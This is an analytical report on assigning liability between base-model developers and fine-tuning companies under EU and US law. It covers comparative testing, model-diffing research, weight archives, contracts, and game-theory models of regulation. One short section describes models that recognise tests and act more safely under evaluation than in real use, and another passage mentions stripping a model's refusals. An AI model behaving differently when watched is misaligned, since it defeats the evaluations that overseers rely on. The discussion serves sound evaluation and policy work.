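Some faults occur only when two parties' changes are combined. Suppose a modifier trains an adapter for one version of a base model, and the base developer then releases an update. The failure rates below are invented.

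| | Without the adapter | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Updated base model | 0.8% | 6.0% |

The adapter adds 5.2 points compared with the updated base model alone, so the rule makes the modifier responsible. But the update also adds 4.8 points compared with the old model and adapter, which would make the base developer responsible. Both comparisons are correct. The update made the base model slightly safer, and the adapter did little harm on the version the modifier built it for.

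Testing all four combinations shows that the fault comes from the interaction, but not who should have tested the new combination before release. The companies have to decide that in advance. For example, they could agree that the modifier will repeat its tests before accepting an update and that the base developer will give it time to do so.

### New uses and faulty documents

A modified model may do a job that the base developer never tested. Running the modifier's tests on the original may not reveal whether a bias came from the base model, because the original may be unable to do the job. If it refuses to assess insurance applicants or gives every applicant the same answer, it will show no discrimination. Yet it may already have learned an association between nationality and risk that fine-tuning taught the modified model to express.

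The insurer can make the comparison fairer by giving the original model detailed instructions and a few worked examples, then measuring how well it does the task. If the original still performs poorly, the test cannot locate the source. The base developer's warnings also matter in such cases. Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the developer responsible for risks that come only from a customer's use, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warn about limitations it knew of.

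Retrieval systems need a different comparison because their answers depend on documents as well as the model. In Hacker and Holweg's maintenance example, an assistant gives workers outdated instructions. Testing the original model without the company's manuals would reveal little, because it would not have the outdated text, so the tester should give both models the same passages.

| Passage given to both models | Result | Likely source |
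|---|---|---|
| Outdated manual | Both repeat the old instruction | The document |
| Current manual | Only the modified model gets it wrong | The modification |
| Current manual | Both get it wrong | The base model, or the way the software presents the passage |

If the retrieval software found the wrong manual when the right one was available, the fault lies in the search. To distinguish these cases after an accident, the company has to save the passages that the assistant retrieved, since the document store may have changed by then. The rule also doesn't cover errors in a manual supplied by the machine's manufacturer, which neither the base developer nor the modifier introduced.

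### Models that behave differently under test

A model that can recognise a test might behave more safely during it than in real use. If the original and modified models did this equally well, the comparison would show no difference, even if both were dangerous. If the modification changed only the ability to recognise tests, the scores could differ even though the models behaved the same way in real use.

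Testers can make tests harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use by taking prompts from real use and removing personal details. They can also check whether the model's behaviour after release matches the test results, and examine its internal calculations. None of these methods guarantees that a tester will catch a model that behaves differently when tested.

General safety tests can miss deliberately harmful fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI auditor the training data and both versions of each model. The auditor detected 56.2% of harmful cases with a 1% rate of false alarms, compared with 19.4% when it could use only a standard safety benchmark. It had trouble with harmless data that accidentally weakened safety, which is the more likely problem for an ordinary company. Egler and colleagues also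 assumed that the original model was harmless, so their method cannot show that a fault came from the base developer.

### Tools for finding unexpected differences

Standard tests find only the problems their designers thought of. Researchers have therefore developed "model diffing", which looks for differences between two models without relying on a list of expected faults. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares this to version-control software that shows programmers which lines of code have changed.

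Some of these tools need only the models' answers, so a customer of a closed API could use them. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the descriptions into general claims, for example that one model gives more dangerous advice. The researchers then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

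One test model had learned to give risky financial advice. The method detected that the model gave harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4% of the new comparisons. It also showed that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it detected an undocumented increase in the use of tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers.

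The method failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely affected the model's answers to general prompts. An insurer might miss discrimination for the same reason unless it tested with insurance prompts. Kempf and colleagues do not consider the method ready to serve as a safety audit on its own.

Tools with more access to the models can detect changes before they appear in the answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next word. If the probability of a dangerous word rises from 0.01% to 1%, most answers still won't contain it, but the scores will show the hundredfold increase. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mentions a related technique by Aranguri and McGrath that exaggerates the differences between the two models' scores so that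 rare behaviour appears more often. The technique could help a modifier find a failure without tens of thousands of prompts, but it would not show how often the failure occurs in normal use.

Other tools compare the models' internal activity. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested one such tool on ten models that had been given a known behaviour, such as belief in a false fact. The tool reliably found internal features that caused the new behaviour. The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters and their changes were narrow and deliberate, so the result may not hold for a large model that a company has trained on mixed records.

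A feature found in the modified model does not necessarily come from the modification, even when testers have full access to both models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a challenge for the field. One remedy is to change the data and the model in separate stages to see which change makes the feature appear.

A few teams already run parts of this comparison on practical models. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) describes checking 600 test responses for toxic content, using both a therapy model and its base model. Six hundred responses are enough to reveal a common problem but not to rule out a rare one. If none were toxic, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

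No published trial of the full scheme is known. Such a trial would need a base developer and an independent modifier to test their own models, exchange results and use the attribution rule to determine the source of a fault. Existing studies show that comparison can work when one team controls both models, but not whether two companies with competing interests would cooperate or accept the result.

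### A store of reference copies

The comparison is possible only while someone can still run the original. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary archive where base developers would deposit the weights of their unmodified models, but not the training data, which is too large and sensitive. If a modified model later caused harm, an investigator could check whether the original had the same fault.

If a developer had deposited nothing, a court hearing a claim for damages would presume that the original model was defective or its developer at fault, unless the developer showed that the original did not produce the harmful output. Hacker and Holweg accept that this presumption would need new legislation, since courts are unlikely to create one just because a voluntary store exists.

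The developer could still keep its model private by rebutting the presumption with documentation that others can verify, or by showing its evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. This protects trade secrets better than a public store. However, the documentation would have to cover the fault in question, so a developer that had never tested for insurance discrimination would probably need to run the model again.

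Security is a larger problem for the most capable closed models. A store that held many companies' weights would be an attractive target, and a thief could copy a model and remove its safeguards. Hacker and Holweg do not set out security rules. One option is to leave the weights with the developer and deposit only a hash, which would later prove that the developer had handed over the right file. Another is a secure testing centre that accepts prompts and returns answers without releasing the weights. The hash is cheaper, but it is useless if the developer loses or deletes the file.

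Storing the files would cost little compared with running them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes. Loading the larger model would require at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The store would also need to include the software and settings, because Kübler and colleagues saw scores change when they ran the same weights on a different system. If the base developer sold the model with a system prompt and filters, the weights alone would not reproduce what the modifier used.

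For open models, much of the reference store already exists. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) describes the platform as the largest repository of machine-learning models as of January 2025. But uploaders can remove or replace files, so the reference store would need permanent copies with recorded hashes. The law could treat a permanent public release as a deposit. Otherwise, a student who published a small model might face the presumption merely for not registering it.

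Retired API models are the hardest case. A modifier that never had the weights cannot test the original after the developer shuts it down. A developer that has deleted its only copy cannot run new tests to rebut the presumption either, so developers have a reason to deposit or archive a model before deleting it. That incentive would not help with models already deleted.

Until a store exists, an API customer can test the original itself before releasing its product and save the prompts, answers, settings and dates. These records would allow a paired comparison with later versions, but they would not show how the original would have answered a new prompt that caused an accident two years later.

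## Settling liability and contract terms

A company that meets all its duties under the AI Act can still have to pay for harm caused by a model it modified. The Act sets out what providers must test and document, but it does not let injured people claim damages. They have to sue under product liability law, which mainly covers physical injury and damage to consumers' property, or under other national rules, such as those on negligence and discrimination. These laws define the responsible party differently, so a modifier that is not a model provider under the Act can still be liable.

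### When a modifier counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products, expressly including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, meaning that an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

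Complying with the law protects a manufacturer from liability only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. If a manufacturer breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, courts must presume that the product was defective. Failing to adopt a copyright policy would therefore not trigger this presumption in an injury case against a modifier that had become a model provider.

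Most companies that sell a product built on a modified model will be manufacturers, however little they changed the model. Under Article 8(1), a manufacturer is liable for defects in its product, including defects in the components it built in. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems under the AI Act also count as manufacturers.

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a base model and sells it inside an app that advises people on their medicines. The firm is liable to its users for the whole app, even if the dangerous advice came from the base model. The base developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the app defective, unless it proves that the app's design or the firm's instructions caused the defect.

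A company can also become a manufacturer by putting its name on a product and presenting itself as the maker. The firm that renamed GPT-4 "PromptCompany-GPT" would find it harder to deny being a manufacturer than to deny being a provider under the AI Act, because a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed.

Under Article 8(2) of the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product already on the market "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it commercially, or puts it to commercial use, counts as its manufacturer. This could cover a company that fine-tunes an open model and publishes the new weights as part of its business. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model is probably exempt, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds the hobbyist's model into a product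 may still be liable.

The condition about control matters for fine-tuning through an API. A manufacturer has control if it carries out or consents to a modification, or if it can supply updates. A base developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers probably has control. The customer would then not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), although it could still be one because of the app it sells. The base developer could not escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after it first released the model.

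Open licences are harder to classify because a licence that permits fine-tuning could count as consent to every later modification. In that case, Article 8(2) would rarely apply to open models, and their developers could be liable for changes they did not know about. A court might avoid this result by requiring consent to a specific modification, but the directive's definition of control leaves unclear whether such consent is required.

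### Whether a new provider is also a new manufacturer

Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification in two steps. If EU or national product safety rules already set a threshold, that threshold applies. If they do not, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
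- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification should set the threshold, because they consider the Act more specific than the main alternative, the General Product Safety Regulation. That regulation covers consumer products and has its own risk-based test. Whether it covers standalone software is disputed, although European Commission guidance includes apps. On Hacker and Holweg's reading, a company that becomes a new provider by modifying a model would automatically be a new manufacturer, if it met the other conditions of Article 8(2).

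This would let a company assess a modification once for both purposes. It would also apply the same definition to a model whether it is used in a toy or a web service. But the argument depends on the AI Act having a suitable threshold for models. The Act's definition of a substantial modification was written for AI systems, and the one-third compute rule appears only in non-binding guidelines.

Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter open model on 100 million tokens of posts from health forums and releases the result commercially. The training uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. The original model refused to recommend dangerous doses of medicine, but the new one recommends them, and someone who follows its advice is injured.

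| Test a court might apply | Is the modification substantial? |
|---|---|
| The Commission's one-third indicator, used alone | No |
| Hacker and Holweg's combined test of compute and consequences | Yes, if a scan would have found the risk |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Probably, if it covers the model |
| The directive's own two conditions | Probably, unless the base developer foresaw the change |

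If a court adopted the one-third indicator for liability, the company would not be a manufacturer under Article 8(2). The base developer could try to show that its model was safe when released, and the injured person might have to prove negligence instead. Hacker and Holweg avoid this gap because they would also make the company a provider under the AI Act. Matching the manufacturer and provider categories protects injured people only if the AI Act's test includes risk. Without that change, the directive's own conditions are better suited to liability, because a high compute threshold exists to spare small firms regulatory work and has little to do with who should compensate an injured person.

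Under the directive, a modification is not substantial if the manufacturer foresaw it in its risk assessment. Careful base developers now test how fine-tuning could make their models dangerous, so a modifier could cite those tests to argue that its own change was foreseen. Thorough testing by the base developer could then make the modifier less likely to count as a manufacturer. A court could limit this weakness by asking whether the developer foresaw the particular change, such as training on unreliable medical advice, and not just fine-tuning in general.

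### Proving a defect and finding its source

Someone injured by the medicines app can sue its maker over the finished product without finding out whether the fault came from the base model or the fine-tuning. Article 10 requires them to prove the defect, the damage and the link between the two, but courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Courts also presume that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

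A further presumption applies in technically complex cases where proving the defect or its effect would be excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or effect is likely. This could plausibly apply to a modified language model, since an outsider cannot inspect the training data or rerun the model. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Comparative testing matters when a company tries to defend itself. Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier that counts as a manufacturer under Article 8(2) is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and an old, faulty steering column. But full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so no part is clearly unaffected. With LoRA, the original weights stay the same, but the adapter changes what the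 whole model produces.

The modifier could argue that a fault is unrelated to its change if the original model fails in the same way and just as often. It needs access to the original model to prove this, so a modifier that can no longer run that model may lose a defence that would have succeeded. The maker of the medicines app cannot use this defence if it is liable as the app's manufacturer, because the defence covers only those who become manufacturers under Article 8(2).

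The directive also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. A modifier might claim that it could not have known harmless-looking data would weaken a model's refusals, but that would be hard to sustain because Qi and colleagues published evidence of the effect in 2023. The test concerns the objective state of knowledge, so the defence does not help a company that hadn't read the research.

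Germany's new law could help claimants obtain evidence from a base developer they have not sued. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can order third parties, including suppliers, to disclose evidence. An independent expert can examine sensitive material such as source code and training data without immediately showing it to the other side. But third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court does not presume that the product was defective if they withhold evidence.

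A base developer's records may also be gone before the last claim is filed. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification starts a new 10-year period for the modified product. If a base model comes out in 2027 and another company releases a substantially modified version in 2033, people can file claims over the modified version until 2043. But a base developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice only has to keep its documentation until 2037.

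### National laws before the deadline

A directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states had to pass theirs by 9 December 2026. At least four had done so about a month before the deadline. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other countries as having drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. That list leaves out Germany and conflicts with Reed Smith's more detailed entry for Lithuania.

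Many other countries looked likely to be late. Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress in France or Spain. Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where a country is late, injured people generally cannot sue a company directly under the directive and have to rely on existing national law.

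National laws will also differ. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, while nine other countries keep it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed an easier test for the presumption in technically complex cases. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules. The same fine-tuned model could therefore lead to different liability outcomes in different countries until the Court of Justice decides.

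### Discrimination, false accusations and other harms

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim. A worker hurt by following a maintenance assistant's outdated instructions could qualify. An applicant unfairly rejected by the car insurer's chatbot could not, nor could the law professor falsely accused of misconduct in a fine-tuned model's output, so both would have to rely on national law.

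Hacker and Holweg argue that liability for discrimination is strict and that anyone who makes a significant causal contribution can be liable for the full amount. The car insurer would be an obvious defendant because it chose the training data and used the chatbot's assessments. The base developer could be liable too if its model already discriminated.

When both companies are liable, the applicant can usually recover the full amount from either one. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other, which lawyers call recourse. Suppose the base model treats the two applicants differently in 12 of 1,000 matched pairs, and the chatbot does so in 60, including the same 12. If the insurer pays an applicant €5,000, it might argue that the base model accounts for 12/60 of the problem and ask its developer for €1,000. A court need not use this formula, because national law decides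 how to divide the cost, but the paired test would give it some evidence to consider.

Joint liability also protects the applicant if one company cannot pay. If the insurer became insolvent, a base developer that was also liable might have to pay the full €5,000, with little chance of recovering the insurer's share.

Most claims for harm outside the directive require proof of fault. Each company has to take reasonable precautions, and Hacker and Holweg expect courts to judge these by how much control the company had over the model and its outputs. A modifier that holds the weights could be expected to test them, while one that only writes prompts might just need to check the answers and add filters. Courts may use the AI Act as a guide to what is reasonable, even for products that are not high-risk. In some countries, including Germany, breaking a law that protects individuals can itself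 support a claim for damages.

A company's duties can also grow once it learns of a problem. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box if it failed to act after being told about them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to language models and to the companies that modify them. An incident report from a modifier could therefore oblige the base developer to investigate. This makes the report more useful but may make some developers reluctant to invite reports.

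The main difficulty for claimants is proof. The product liability presumptions do not apply to these claims, so a rejected applicant may have to show which company was at fault without seeing the data or the model. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease this burden, then withdrew it in 2025. Hacker and Holweg want it revived to support the lighter rules they propose for minor modifications.

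Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. That argument overlooks the fact that when a regulator fines a company under the Act, the fine does not compensate the applicant.

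Italy has adopted its own liability rules for AI. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. They can also claim directly from the liable company's insurer, which helps if the company cannot pay.

### Claims against technology suppliers in the United States

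The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so courts apply state rules on negligence and defective products. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether those rules could apply to a company that supplied the technology behind another company's chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

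The founders had developed language models at Google before leaving to start the company. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing services to the app and knew of the dangers. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app maker's wrongdoing.

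At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Google had done. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. No court decided whether Google was liable, and the 2025 order does not bind other courts.

The reasoning still matters for sharing tests between companies. A developer that publishes weights and has no contact with modifiers is much less involved than Google allegedly was, but one that helps a customer fine-tune and test a model comes closer to helping integrate it. Federated compliance depends on this kind of help, so American developers might see a legal risk in cooperating. They could reduce that risk by sharing test results in a standard form and leaving design decisions to the customer.

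A base model developer would still face some legal risk if it stayed out of a customer's project. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio ruling that failing to design a product against foreseeable misuse can be a defect. A claimant could make a similar argument against a developer that released a capable model knowing how easily others could remove its safeguards.

The AI LEAD Act, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A company that deployed another developer's system and substantially modified it could be liable as a developer, much as under Article 8(2) of the European directive.

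### What the companies can agree between themselves

Contracts determine much of what happens between the companies after one of them has paid. The key term is often an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's costs if someone else sues. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023, which it has since replaced, and Meta's April 2025 licence and use policy for Llama 4 illustrate how base developers use these promises.

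| | OpenAI, 2023 | Meta, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the model for a particular use | The customer must judge whether outputs are accurate and suitable | Companies building on the model should test it for their own application |
| Claims by outsiders | OpenAI covers some intellectual property claims, but not those caused by the customer's fine-tuning; the customer covers claims about its own application | The licensee covers claims arising from its use or distribution of the model; Meta offers no indemnity |
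| Restrictions relevant to modifiers | No reverse engineering, and no training of competing models on outputs | No deliberate removal of safety measures |

ConductAtlas' *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing* quotes Llama 4's model card, which advises companies to "perform safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before deployment. The quoted clause sets no minimum standard for those tests. Meta's terms give companies based in the EU no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, so a car insurer based there could not lawfully build on one.

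Both sets of terms would leave the car insurer paying for most claims about its chatbot. OpenAI's indemnity covers intellectual property claims, but not discrimination claims. Under either set, the insurer might have to cover the base developer's costs if an applicant sued both companies. A large insurer could negotiate better terms for API access, but someone who downloads an open model usually has to accept the licence as written.

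A contract that supported federated compliance would need different terms. It could require the base developer to keep the original version available, run an agreed set of tests on it after an incident and share the results within a fixed time. The modifier could promise to keep its record of changes and report serious failures. Each company could then pay in proportion to what the tests showed, and a neutral expert could settle disagreements. Reed Smith also advises companies to make sure their contracts give them access to the information they would need to defend against a claim.

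The AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems. Under Article 25(4), the provider of such a system and a company that supplies a component, such as a model, must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office can recommend voluntary template terms for these agreements but does not have to write any. A recruitment firm could use Article 25(4) to ask for help with testing, but the car insurer could not because its chatbot is not high-risk.

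The Product Liability Directive gives small software suppliers some protection. Suppose a ten-person firm supplies a fine-tuned model to a large maker of medical apps. If the model injures a patient, the app maker could normally recover money from the firm. Under Article 12(2), the app maker cannot do this if it waived that right in the contract and the firm was a small enterprise when it put the model on the market. The German and Slovak drafts for implementing the directive left this rule out, and the German government considered existing contract law sufficient.

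Article 15 prohibits any of these terms from reducing what the companies owe an injured person under the directive. The patient can therefore still claim the full amount from the small firm if its model was defective. The firm could then seek a contribution from the app maker, but its protection under the contract is worth little if the app maker is insolvent.

Contracts also fail when the base developer cannot identify the modifier. Someone can download a Meta model, remove its refusals and publish the result under a false name. The licence may forbid this and require the person to indemnify Meta, but Meta would have to find them first, and they might have no money to pay.

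## Choosing which party should carry which duties

Which party should carry a duty depends on the danger. When every version of a model inherits a weakness from the base, the base developer can usually fix it more cheaply than thousands of modifiers can. A modifier is better placed to find a fault in its own data, but many modifiers are small firms, and some are anonymous or malicious. One economic model suggests that a weak safety standard imposed only on modifiers could make finished products less safe, although a later model does not show this effect.

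### Duties on the base developer

The case for regulating base developers rests mainly on the least-cost avoider principle. Hacker and Holweg cite Guido Calabresi's *The Cost of Accidents* (1970), a founding work on the idea. Suppose a base model gives dangerous advice about combining medicines, and 1,000 companies build on it. If the base developer can correct the fault for €300,000, while each company would have to spend €2,000 to correct it separately, having the base developer do it saves €1.7 million. It also protects the users of companies that would never have noticed the problem.

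The same principle favors making the car insurer in the earlier example, rather than the base developer, responsible for preventing discrimination in the insurer's chatbot. The insurer already has the records and knows the business, while the base developer would have to study car insurance and every other use of its model. A lawmaker therefore has to identify the least-cost avoider separately for each danger. The comparison should also include how much harm each measure prevents, since a cheap safeguard may be poor value if ordinary fine-tuning removes it.

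Base developers are easier to supervise because there are fewer of them, and Williams and colleagues note that these developers generally have the resources to reduce risks. However, a regulator with power only over base developers could not order a modifier to withdraw a dangerous version.

### Duties on the modifier

A modifier chooses the new data and usually knows who will use the result. If the law puts duties directly on modifiers, a regulator can act against the company that created the danger. Williams and colleagues add that well-meaning modifiers would know from clear duties what the law requires of them. Even a simple registration requirement would show regulators who is modifying which models.

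The party closest to the harm may be the least able to prevent it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the companies customising a model for a particular setting are often smaller and less technically capable than its original developer. They also depend on that developer for information. A law that put all the testing on modifiers would therefore still need to make base developers share what they know.

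### Joint duties

Accident law also offers an argument for regulating both parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rules don't hold responsible will tend to do too little to prevent it. If only the insurer were responsible for its chatbot, the base developer would have less reason to make its model's refusals withstand fine-tuning. The insurer would likewise have less reason to check its records for bias if only the base developer were responsible.

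Joint duties can also match responsibility to control. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users. This can undermine risk management when users lack practical control. Hacker and Holweg propose federated compliance, in which each party tests what it controls. They would also increase duties with the extent of the modification and the likelihood and severity of harm.

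But when two companies share a duty, each may leave the work to the other. A law that only required both to "ensure safety" would invite this. Assigning each test to one company would be clearer. For example, the base developer could repeat the general safety tests when fine-tuning happens on its servers, and the modifier could repeat them when it holds the weights. The law would also need a default for cases where the two companies have no contact, as often happens with open models.

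### Liability with voluntary guidance

A lawmaker could instead impose no new testing duties and rely on courts to make companies pay for harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how product liability can hold every party in a supply chain responsible to the injured person and let the court decide who ultimately pays. Under this approach, the lawmaker would not have to predict which company will cause which problem.

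Williams and colleagues see further advantages in liability and guidance. Liability can cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, and it targets harm that has happened. Guidance may need no legislation, so a government can use it to try out requirements before making them compulsory. Guidance can also influence what courts regard as reasonable care, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

However, legal doctrine develops slowly, and claimants usually know much less about a model than its developers do. Liability also deters poorly when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay. A firm with €1 million in assets can lose at most €1 million, whether it causes €1 million of damage or €1 billion. This matters especially for the catastrophic risks that concern many regulators of base models.

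### Introducing duties in stages

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both parties. Modifiers would choose only base models whose developers supply documentation, accept incident reports and publish responsible-use policies. If they suspected that a change had increased a risk, they would assess that risk, possibly with the base developer's help, and release the model only if they could make the risk acceptable. Base developers would recommend tests, label versions clearly and warn modifiers whose changes seemed to have made a model more dangerous.

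This guidance relies partly on developers losing customers if they withhold information. There is little sign of that market pressure so far. Other developers widely modify Llama and Qwen, even though the companies that make them scored poorly on public transparency.

Where a law already requires base developers to reduce risks, Williams and colleagues would extend that requirement to risks from later modifications. Regulators would introduce duties for modifiers only if monitoring showed that modified models still caused enough harm to justify them, and only for modifiers whose changes might create an unacceptable risk.

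The gradual approach avoids burdening thousands of firms before anyone knows whether it is necessary. Its weakness is that moving to the last stage requires evidence of harm from modifiers, and a regulator could wait indefinitely for evidence that nobody is collecting. Williams and colleagues themselves call verifiable cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce".

Requiring modifiers of the most capable models, from the start, to register and to report serious incidents would help fill this gap without adding much burden. For catastrophic risks, a regulator should not wait for harm before adding duties. A test showing that a cheap modification gives a model a dangerous ability could be enough to justify them.

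### Bargaining between the base developer and the modifier

A duty on either the base developer or the modifier can change how much the other spends on safety. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) uses game theory to study how the two companies divide the work of improving a model. The base developer (the "generalist") and the modifier (the "domain specialist") first agree how to share future revenue. The base developer then brings the technology to a certain level of performance, and the modifier decides whether to improve it further.

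In one example, the companies agree to split revenue 80/20. The generalist raises performance to 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and the product earns 25. The generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, and each pays its own development costs. The specialist can get a share even if its costs are much higher, because it can walk away and leave the generalist without that market.

In one economic model, specialists who could adapt a base AI model fall into three groups. Contributors invest in improving the technology, free-riders sell it without further investment, and abstainers do not adopt it. The economic model does not include regulation, but it suggests that expensive duties could turn contributors into abstainers, and that duties applying only to companies that modify a model could make free-riding more attractive.

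### How a weak standard could backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added a regulator and a second variable, safety. The game runs as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the base developer, the modifier or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share revenue.
3. The base developer chooses the model's initial performance and safety, or withdraws.
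4. The modifier chooses the final performance and safety, or withdraws.
5. The companies share the revenue, which depends on the finished product.

If either company withdraws, both earn nothing. The effect is easiest to see in a version where only safety matters. Let *s*₀ be the safety level the base developer reaches, *s*₁ the final level and δ the base developer's share of the revenue. With the simplest values for costs and revenue, the profits are:

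base developer: δ*s*₁ − *s*₀²

modifier: (1 − δ)*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. If the companies share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each profits most by adding 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the modifier to reach a safety level of 0.4, slightly less than the unregulated level. The base developer can stop investing in safety, because the modifier will have to provide it. Raising safety from 0 to 0.4 costs the modifier 0.16, and its half of the revenue is 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and stays in the market. The base developer earns 0.2 without spending anything, so its profit is higher than it was without regulation, even though the product is less safe.

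The table applies the same formulas to other standards, keeping the equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Level reached by base developer | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Modifier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the modifier | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 for the base developer | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1 for the modifier | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
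| 0.5 for the base developer and 1 for the modifier | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.4 lowers safety when it applies to the modifier and raises it when it applies to the base developer. A strict standard for the modifier alone also raises safety, but it leaves the modifier with no profit, so a slightly higher cost would drive it out of the market. When suitable standards apply to both, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation.

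Even when the base developer and the modifier can both gain by investing more, a simple agreement to do so may fail. Once the base developer has made its larger investment, the modifier can increase its own profit by doing less than it promised. The base developer expects this and invests less in the first place. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device that lets each company rely on the other to do its part.

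The researchers also simulated 49,686 games that included performance as well as safety. Safety again fell when the standard was just below the level reached without regulation and applied mostly to the modifier. In some simulations with a standard for the modifier alone, the base developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the modifier.

### What the backfiring result depends on

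The result needs several conditions:

- Customers pay more for a safer product. Otherwise neither company would invest in safety without regulation, and a standard could not reduce it.
- The companies share revenue. A base developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from the modifier's product has no such investment to withdraw.
- The base developer moves first and can predict how the modifier will respond.
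- The modifier can make up for the missing safety work and still cover its costs.
- The standard is only slightly weaker than what the market already provides. In the example, it must lie between 0.375 and 0.5. Lower standards have no effect, and higher ones increase safety.

The size of the effect also depends on how the companies bargain over revenue. In a worked example with a minimum safety standard of 0.49 for the modifier, Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit. Final safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the base developer's share of the revenue rises from 50% to about 88% and the modifier only breaks even.

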